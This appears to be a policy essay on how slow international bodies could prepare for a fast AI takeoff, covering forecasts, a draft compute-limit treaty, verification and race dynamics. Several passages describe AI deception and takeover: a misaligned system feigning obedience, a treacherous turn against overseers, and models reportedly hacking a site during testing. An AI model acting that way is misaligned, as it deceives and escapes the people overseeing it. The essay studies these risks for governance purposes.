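# What slow international institutions can contribute before a fast AI takeoff

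## What is a fast AI takeoff, and why would international bodies be too slow for it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to ability far beyond any human's. People expect a distinct period of this kind, and not just steady improvement, because AI systems may learn to do AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, explains that once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems, progress might accelerate and capabilities might rise very quickly. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics have often doubted that AI systems could produce better computer chips fast enough to drive one. But better software could make AI much more capable on existing chips, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research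 group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

International bodies such as the United Nations and the organisations that oversee treaties usually take months or years to reach a decision, as do negotiations over new treaties. If a takeoff takes less time than that, a body that starts deliberating when the emergency begins will not reach a decision before it ends.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave time to build new institutions, while a moderate one would leave time to use existing institutions but hardly to create others. In a fast one, he argued, everything would depend on preparations already made. The term "fast takeoff" has since broadened. For the purposes of international politics,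 a takeoff is fast if AI goes from being able to do most AI research to far exceeding human ability within days to a few months, which includes the short end of Bostrom's moderate category.

### How fast could it go?

Forethought's 2025 paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that an explosion driven by the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, counting gains from both software and growing computing power, while the explosion's gains come from software alone. Even the 20% case might not be a fast takeoff in the sense above, because ten years of progress in one year, though extremely disruptive, could still leave months between the first clear signs and systems far beyond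 human ability.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, provides a second set of estimates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time between an "automated coder" and superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The group defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from the first to the second in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. With his settings, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

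Much of the disagreement about speed is over one ratio. AI speeds up AI research by some factor, and the ratio is how long each doubling of that factor takes compared with the doubling before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 20 months (6 ÷ 0.3). If each later one takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take almost four years. The ratio depends on how quickly AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median ratio is 1.2 when better research judgement is the only source of improvement. It falls below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoff is somewhat faster in the full model than these ratios suggest, because computing power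 also grows and coding also improves.

The AI Futures Project has since moved a little towards slower takeoffs. Its mid-2026 update began to count the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a software discovery, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its three forecasters also assumed, with 25% probability, that getting from an automated coder to an AI matching top experts would take at least six months, to allow for research steps that have to happen one after another. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits, with no government holding them back. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project uses 33. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development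 (R&D) by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, which is an enormous change but one that takes years.

None of these models was built to estimate how likely a takeoff of days to a few months is, which is the question that matters to a treaty body. That probability must be some fraction of Lifland's 30%, but nobody has good grounds for saying which fraction. The forecasters themselves stress that their modelling relies heavily on guesses.

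Evidence from inside AI companies does not settle the matter either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. These statements can both be true, because AI may do a large share of the work behind each gain while gains still arrive at about the old rate, if the work has become harder or if people remain the bottleneck.

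The signs of acceleration are stronger at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week study in which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the result as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Outsiders cannot easily check either reading because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence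 METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubled pace is still far from a takeoff, because three years of progress would take eighteen months, which falls short of even the milder of Forethought's two cases. But if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, and all the models described above start from that feedback. It would be rash to plan as though a fast takeoff were either certain or impossible.

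### Speed, suddenness and warning

Debates about takeoff tend to conflate how fast capabilities grow, how suddenly people lose control, and how much warning they get. These don't always go together, and the growth rate matters least to an institution that has to respond.

A sudden takeover is one in which an AI system seizes decisive control before people recognise that an attempt is under way. Warning time is the interval between the first recognised sign of an emergency and the moment when a response can no longer help. A sign that sits unread in a company's logs does not start the warning time, and a takeover can be sudden even if it leaves such signs.

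A fast takeoff can still give warning. In *AI 2027*, the main milestones, from an AI that outperforms human programmers to superintelligence, fall within months of each other. One of the systems is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it hides this by appearing obedient. Yet researchers at the fictional company find evidence of the problem, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press while people can still shut the system down. The takeover comes long enough afterward that the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) has a segment on why it takes so long. The characters have weeks to act but lack an agreed idea of what to do.

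Now suppose that AI capabilities grow steadily over ten years, and companies, ministries and armed forces hand more work each year to AI systems that do it well. If one of these systems has goals of its own, and can tell that showing them early would get it retrained or switched off, it has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to move only when it expects to win. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, and *Rapid AI Takeover*, an online research summary, uses the phrase "strategic betrayal". Even after watching the takeoff for a decade, people might have only hours, or no time at all, to respond to the takeover.

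Forecasting warning time requires more than a forecast of takeoff speed. Faster growth shortens the warning, because dangerous abilities arrive sooner after the first hints of them. But warning time also depends on how good the monitoring is, how honest companies are and how the AI system itself behaves.

### Where the time goes in an emergency

Responding to an emergency takes five steps: someone detects a sign of danger, others verify that it is real, someone decides what to do, someone with the authority approves the decision, and people on the ground carry it out. All five must be finished within the warning time.

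Detection happens mostly inside AI companies, where it can fail for a long time. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked HuggingFace, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An international body could do little about such a lapse at the time. Company engineers and national authorities also carry out the response, and they can cut the power to a data centre within minutes once told to. A body of many states loses time between detection and response.

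*Verify.* Even people who want to agree can dispute evidence about AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data and the company's cooperation. A rival government would have less access and more reason for suspicion. It might also have an interest in doubting the evidence if accepting it meant halting its own project. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review on proposed global AI bodies, cautions that without decisive evidence about AI's trajectory, a scientific panel might produce more disagreement than consensus.

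With older technologies, this step can take weeks even when there are physical samples to test. Rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, in Syria, on 21 August 2013. UN inspectors were already in the country, but they did not publish their confirmation that sarin had been used until 16 September, and their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets.

International bodies decide slowly because diplomats need instructions from their governments. A delegate who receives a draft text sends it to the capital, where the foreign ministry consults the defence ministry, the intelligence services and perhaps the trade ministry before replying with instructions. An amendment from any other delegation can restart this process. With a hundred governments involved, or even fifteen, talks move only as fast as the slowest one. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such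 as the G7 can often move more quickly because their members already hold similar views. But a club may leave out a state whose cooperation the response needs, and for AI that state is likely to be China.

International bodies can be slow to authorise action because many of them act by consensus, which lets any member delay a decision. In the UN Security Council, a binding resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. The Council therefore could not order a halt to a training run in either country unless that country let the resolution pass.

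The Security Council can state a position within hours but take months to authorise force. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day it happened, but did not authorise force until 29 November. Not all of that delay was procedural, since some of the time went into trying sanctions and moving troops.

A single government can do the same work faster because one chain of command covers the middle three steps. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development with little setup time. This supports letting national authorities act during the emergency itself, but it doesn't settle what role the slower international bodies should have.

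### Moving steps ahead of the emergency

The following analysis examines whether some of these steps can happen before the emergency. States can agree months in advance on how they will respond to an emergency, if they can describe it well enough. Preventing the emergency would do more, because no response would then be needed.

A proposal from Forethought would have the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts declares that an intelligence explosion is beginning. Delegates from countries that also pause would then meet to draft treaties. The proposal acknowledges that some time may pass between the declaration and the start of the meeting, and that in a very fast takeoff the explosion may be far along by then. It considers a takeoff of days or weeks very unlikely, but suggests that states could prepare for one by agreeing ahead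 of time to start the pause as soon as the threshold is crossed. This would not make the meeting any faster, but AI development would be paused while the delegates talk.

Slow institutions could make four contributions of this sort, and each acts on a different part of the chain.

| Contribution | What states would do beforehand | Effect on the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping dangerous training runs | Forbid or restrict the training of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe if misaligned or misused, for example above a limit on the computing operations used in training | Makes all five unnecessary for any emergency it prevents |
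| Sharing knowledge of AI progress | Build a common picture of capabilities and incidents, which each state knows the others hold too | Brings part of detect and verify forward |
| Negotiating responses in advance | Write a response playbook: a plan that sets out who does what once stated conditions, the triggers, occur | Brings decide forward |
| Approving later national action in advance | Accept before the event that a given kind of action by one state or a few would be justified | Brings authorise forward |

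The categories in the table overlap. A playbook is of little use if states cannot agree that its trigger has occurred, so it depends on the shared knowledge in the row above it. To approve an action in advance, states need a description of it, and a playbook is the natural place for one. A ban on dangerous training runs needs inspectors or instruments to check that states are complying, and those instruments may also give the first sign of an emergency.

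In every case, national governments and companies still have to carry out the response. A playbook can name the people responsible and give them a chance to rehearse, but somebody with physical access to the machines still has to act. Each of the four also requires states to reach an agreement about an event that some of them do not expect, and ordinary diplomacy often takes years to produce one.

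## Can a slow body stop a dangerous training run before it starts?

A treaty may take years to negotiate, but once in force it applies continuously, without anyone having to convene a meeting. A company that starts a forbidden training run is breaking the rule from the first hour, even if governments have not yet decided how to respond. Deadlock between states, which leaves developers free to carry on when there is no rule, keeps a prohibition in place once one exists, because lifting it also takes agreement.

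Negotiators have to describe the danger years in advance, but nobody can yet tell from the plans for a training run whether the resulting model will be dangerous. Most proposals therefore regulate something that inspectors can count. A compute threshold, for example, applies a rule to any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. That number is only a rough proxy for danger, and much of what could go wrong with such an agreement comes from the mismatch.

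### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

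The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible and would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would carry out inspections and adjust definitions day to day, though either Council member could veto its decisions. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the coalition, which would give countries that want them a reason to join. The drafters concede that neither government is worried enough to sign now.

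The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use, and cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility approve in writing. Runs below 10²² need no approval. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical systems or self-driving cars.

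A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of these, and nobody can recall them. An agreement can still stop people from improving them much. The main limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow.

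Inspectors can do little to enforce a limit on operations unless they know where the chips are. The draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find these clusters and submit a register of them, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks practical because so few firms can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine needed to produce them.

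Inside declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared work. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. If someone suspected a hidden site, the Council could order an inspection, and the host state would have 24 hours to let the team in. The United States and China would also keep gathering intelligence about each other, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

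The draft also restricts research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers in total.

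When one state suspects another of a breach, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council can then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. A state may leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it has to give up its large chip clusters when it leaves.

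Most of this can move at the pace of diplomacy, but the draft gives urgent decisions to people who can act without waiting for diplomats. An inspector can refuse to approve a run. The technical body can order a pause if a model in training shows worrying abilities. Its director-general can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Even so, a government that openly broke the agreement could act before any of these deadlines passed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. The five-day deadline for an answer would not stop a government that already had the chips and had decided to break the agreement. The only safeguards would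 be deterrence and whatever inspectors on the site could do before somebody removed them.

### Certifying states instead

An older proposal, by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), relies far less on foreign inspectors. An international organisation would certify states, and each state would regulate its own companies. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether a country's laws and regulators meet them, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee airline safety. To press countries to comply, participating states would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI if they come from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

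This arrangement also works without fast international decisions, because national regulators approve or reject individual projects and the international body only occasionally checks whether the regulators are doing their job. Governments have to concede less too, since no Chinese inspector would need to approve a training run in Texas.

The drawback of certification is weaker assurance. A rival government can learn from it that a country has adequate rules and a competent regulator, but little about what a given data centre is doing at any particular time. Trade penalties take months to hurt, and by then the offending run would have finished. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government determined to train a dangerous system could move the project into its armed forces. Certification would suit a world in which most governments want safe AI and differ mainly in how well they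 regulate it, whereas MIRI's draft assumes that the two leading powers each expect the other to cheat.

### What inspectors could see

If the parties expect cheating, the agreement depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is complying. Two MIRI researchers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), surveyed the available methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a year before the draft treaty. They concluded that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, given a lot of political will, but that the vast majority of the technical methods need years of development. Until those methods are ready, inspectors would have to rely more on physical access, which governments are least willing to give.

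The obvious way to cheat is to train at an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and leave cameras to check that none go missing. In future, chips might report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer. Neither method finds chips that disappeared before counting began.

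How much this matters depends on how big a hidden cluster has to be. For clusters of different sizes, the table shows the MIRI draft's estimates of how easily authorities could find them and how long each would need for a forbidden run. The times are calculated using the draft's assumption that H100s run at half their top speed, and they ignore the losses from coordinating many chips.

| Number of H100s | How easy to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
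|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be fairly hard to break at a hidden site, because doing so within a year would take several thousand chips in one place. A hundred chips hidden for four months could break the draft's much lower limit. A stricter threshold leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it also lets a smaller, better-hidden project break the rule. Distributed training makes violations even harder to detect, because a cheat could link several small clusters that each look harmless. This is one reason the drafters want to stop research on it.

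Known data centres pose a different problem because inspectors can see the chips but not what they are computing. One approach, similar to financial accounting, is for the operator to record every chip-hour. Inspectors re-run a sample of the recorded jobs to check that the entries are accurate, and the operator then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and none exists. Inspectors could try to recognise training from a facility's power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state trying to disguise it.

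They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model means passing huge amounts of data between chips, while running a finished model to answer questions requires much less. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but allow only a little data in and out of each group. That would be enough to send text to users but too little to train a model efficiently across groups. This approach requires no access to the operator's code and only minor changes to existing equipment.

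Audits of AI companies would have to be very accurate to enforce an absolute limit on training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what all their chips are doing and have an outside auditor check the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to limit the share of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable, but not to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations. If 6% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s went unexplained, those 6,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in two days.

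Much of a modern model's ability comes from training done after pretraining, the main run in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, to make it good at tasks like science and programming. The draft treaty counts both kinds of training towards its limits, but those limits are harder to enforce for reinforcement learning. It consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, which could look a lot like serving customers to an inspector watching network traffic. Limits on connections between chips are therefore probably less effective against reinforcement learning.

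Limits on training also leave room for heavy use of existing models. MIRI's drafters allowed this almost freely because, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence just by running. They added that if such a system appeared, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with far more invasive monitoring. Their assumption about existing systems looks weaker at the end of 2026, now that METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. A state could obey every training limit and still have thousands of copies of an existing model looking for better algorithms on chips that inspectors have approved for ordinary use. The draft forbids that research whoever does it, but it checks compliance mainly by interviewing and watching human researchers, and this kind of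 research could involve very few of them.

Whistleblowers could help with all of these gaps, since a secret project still needs staff, and some of them may fear what they are building. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for verifying a wide range of claims. Whistleblower protection matters most in states that punish disclosure severely, which is also where it is hardest to provide.

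### How a threshold ages

Even if inspectors caught every violation, a limit on training compute would weaken over time, because researchers improve algorithms and data, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

If a dangerous system would need 10²⁶ operations to train today, a limit set ten times lower, at 10²⁵, forbids it. After one year the same system needs a sixth as many operations, about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is still over the limit. After two years it needs about 2.8 × 10²⁴, and anyone may legally train it. The limit fails after ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. A limit ten times stricter, 100 times below the dangerous level, would last only twice as long, ln 100 ÷ ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

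The rate of improvement is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate of threefold improvement a year, which would lengthen these periods to 2.1 and 4.2 years. The starting margin is even less certain because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous system, so nobody can say how long a given limit would remain effective. At either rate, the periods are short for diplomacy. The draft treaty schedules its first review conference three years after it takes effect, and at the sixfold rate even a hundredfold margin would be gone by then.

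The technical body could lower the limit between conferences, but not indefinitely. With each cut, inspectors have to find and watch smaller clusters too. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, less than half of one H100 could do what 16 of them did at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

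Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A jump of that size would use up most of a tenfold margin at once, and ordinary progress at the sixfold rate would use up the rest in a little over two months. In a fast takeoff, the steady rate would also rise. If AI systems made algorithms improve ten times faster than now, a hundredfold margin would last about three months, and the two governments might take that long to agree on a new number.

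This is why the MIRI researchers want to restrict research as well as training. If a ban slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5 times a year, a tenfold margin would last almost six years. They call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, and defend it only because capabilities would otherwise keep rising through better algorithms. The argument is sound, but inspectors would find this restriction the hardest part of the plan to check, since a few people with common hardware might develop an alternative to present methods without being detectable by satellite.

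Another option is to limit something closer to capability itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A limit on loss would not become outdated in the same way, because it applies to the result of training rather than the effort. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the limit. They suggest that an extremely capable model could never use the letter Z, and such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text while losing little real ability. Developers also learn the loss only as training proceeds, so a treaty that forbids a run before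 it starts would have to rely on forecasts of the loss.

Evidence about current models has made the ageing problem look more pressing. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's Claude models would fall below its threshold. A treaty whose drafters had relied on the public estimates would have missed them too.

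The disclosure started an argument about whether agreements based on computing power can work. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for most such agreements, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to do harm. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how many operations the more dangerous abilities require. He noted that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so its strongest may have used more operations.

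Both have a point. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train is at 100 times MIRI's limit, so at the sixfold rate a developer could reproduce it legally in 2.6 years, or sooner if the original took fewer operations. That would be a serious failure only if models of this kind are dangerous, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low. But the disclosure does show that the treaty would begin with less margin than people had supposed.

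### A limit for everyone and a pause by one company

Companies can also hold back voluntarily, much sooner than a treaty could make them. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

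In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, but the delay has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's researchers and everyone else keep working in the meantime.

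Restrictions on research do more in the same model, as these estimates for different measures show:

| Measure | Estimated delay | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |

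Lifland's figures for the waiting periods assume that developers apply the waits throughout takeoff, and he stresses that the figures are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A stricter measure would cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

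Unlike a company's pause, a binding limit covers competitors and does not expire after six weeks. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that applies to everyone removes much of that pressure, as long as everyone believes the others are following it. But coverage has to be wide. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

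The estimate of two to three days suggests that delaying one large run changes little if research continues. A treaty that only postponed large runs would have the same weakness. A permanent limit is stronger because it prevents those runs altogether. It would delay a dangerous model until algorithms improved enough to train one below the limit. This delay would be valuable even if a takeover came without warning, because the prohibition does not depend on anyone noticing an emergency.

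### Would developers rush to train first?

A treaty takes time to come into force. Developers who expect a ban on large training runs next year have a reason to finish their largest runs this year, perhaps with less testing than they would otherwise do. Negotiating the treaty might therefore hasten the dangerous run it is meant to prevent.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. In the months before that date, the United States carried out a series of tests well above the cap, the last of them in March 1976. The treaty ended such tests afterwards, and a few more large explosions did not defeat its purpose, but a single AI system trained before a limit took effect might defeat the purpose of that limit.

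It is unclear how much extra training a rush to beat the deadline would add. The leading companies are already racing, and most are presumably training about as fast as their chips and budgets allow. A deadline could not get many more chips made within a year, but it could lead companies to move chips from serving customers to training, or to start a run before fixing the previous model's faults. On the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so even a month's notice would leave time to train one more large model.

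The MIRI draft reduces the incentive to rush training before the agreement takes effect. Any later training of a model that predates the agreement counts as further training, which the draft limits to 10²³ operations. A developer that rushed through pretraining and left reinforcement learning for later would be barred from most of it. The same limit, a thousandth of the compute for a 10²⁶-operation run, would apply to any run still under way when the agreement took effect. But a developer that finished both stages before then could keep and use the model, because the draft limits training and does not restrict most uses.

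A government that expected to sign the agreement could also start hiding chips during the talks, before the agreement takes effect and the 120 days allowed for registering clusters begin. Scher and colleagues considered registering the largest data centres first and smaller clusters later. This would be easier on inspectors, but they noted that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

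Negotiators could deal with much of this by freezing large runs on the day they announce the talks and treating any model finished after that day as a violation. Large data centres are easy to find, so the two governments could check a temporary freeze at the biggest sites within days or weeks, long before the full register was ready. Only the states where the largest runs take place would need to take part. The freeze would have to surprise the companies, which is difficult when governments depend on them for technical advice.

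Whether a rush would be worse than having no treaty depends on how close the technology is to the dangerous level when talks begin. If dangerous systems are still several years of progress away, a rush brings forward a few months of it, and the limit then holds back the rest for as long as its margin lasts. If they are one large training run away, the announcement could prompt that run, and a treaty without an immediate freeze might do more harm than good. The objection gets stronger the longer states wait, so it supports starting talks early more than it supports never starting them.

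## What does a shared picture of AI progress change before a crisis?

Governments will open talks early only if they think the danger is close, and they will make concessions only if they expect their rivals to do the same. Evidence about AI can affect both judgements, but it helps much less when each government receives it privately than when they all receive it openly, because each government's decision also depends on what it thinks the others believe.

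Suppose American and Chinese intelligence services each discover that a new kind of AI system tends to escape its developers' control. Neither government knows that the other has found this out, so each may expect the other to carry on unaware of the problem. Shared situational awareness requires states to have the same picture of AI capabilities and incidents, and to know that the others have it too.

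### A race between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice, after it weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of catastrophe.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each of two states, racing while the other restrains is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 2, and restraining alone is worth 0. If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to it on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only when p is above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or restrain will race, although it would much prefer that neither did.

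Suppose two rival governments each get 4 if both hold back from racing to build advanced AI, and 2 if both race. If only one races, it wins and the other gets 0. A government that accepts that the winner might lose control of its own AI values winning at only 3. One that does not accept this might value winning at 5, and would race whatever its rival did. If both governments privately accept the danger but each gives only even odds that the other does, neither can put the chance that its rival holds back above 1/2, so both race and get 2 instead of 4. If a scientific body that both trust then publishes the evidence, each might become 90% sure that the other accepts the danger. Provided that governments that accept the danger do hold back, restraint is now worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so both choose restraint even though neither has learned anything new about AI.

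A public assessment helps because each government can see that the other has received it. Good intelligence about the other side can't replace this. Suppose Washington knows that Beijing accepts the danger, but also knows that Beijing thinks there is only a 50% chance that Washington does. Beijing will then race, and Washington will race too because it expects this.

More alarming evidence also lowers how much trust restraint requires. If it cut the value of winning from 3 to 2, a government would have reason to hold back as long as it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. But no amount of shared evidence guarantees restraint. If each government still expects the other to race, racing is worth 2 and restraint is worth nothing, so they would need an agreement or a public commitment to change that expectation.

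Sometimes information alone changes nothing. Suppose both governments have seen all the evidence and still value winning at 5, perhaps because they trust their own engineers to control the system. Racing is then worth 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races, so each government does better by racing whatever it believes about the other. Restraint would become worthwhile only if the payoffs changed, for example through inspections backed by the threat of losing chip supplies. Publishing an assessment could even backfire, because evidence of how much military or economic power AI would bring might raise the value of winning from 3 to 5. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether 3 or 5 is closer to how they value winning, and they may value it differently.

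Scientists who summarise research can inform governments about the danger, but they cannot tell one government whether another has stopped training AI models. Governments would need verification for that, just as they would under a treaty on training runs.

### What governments already receive

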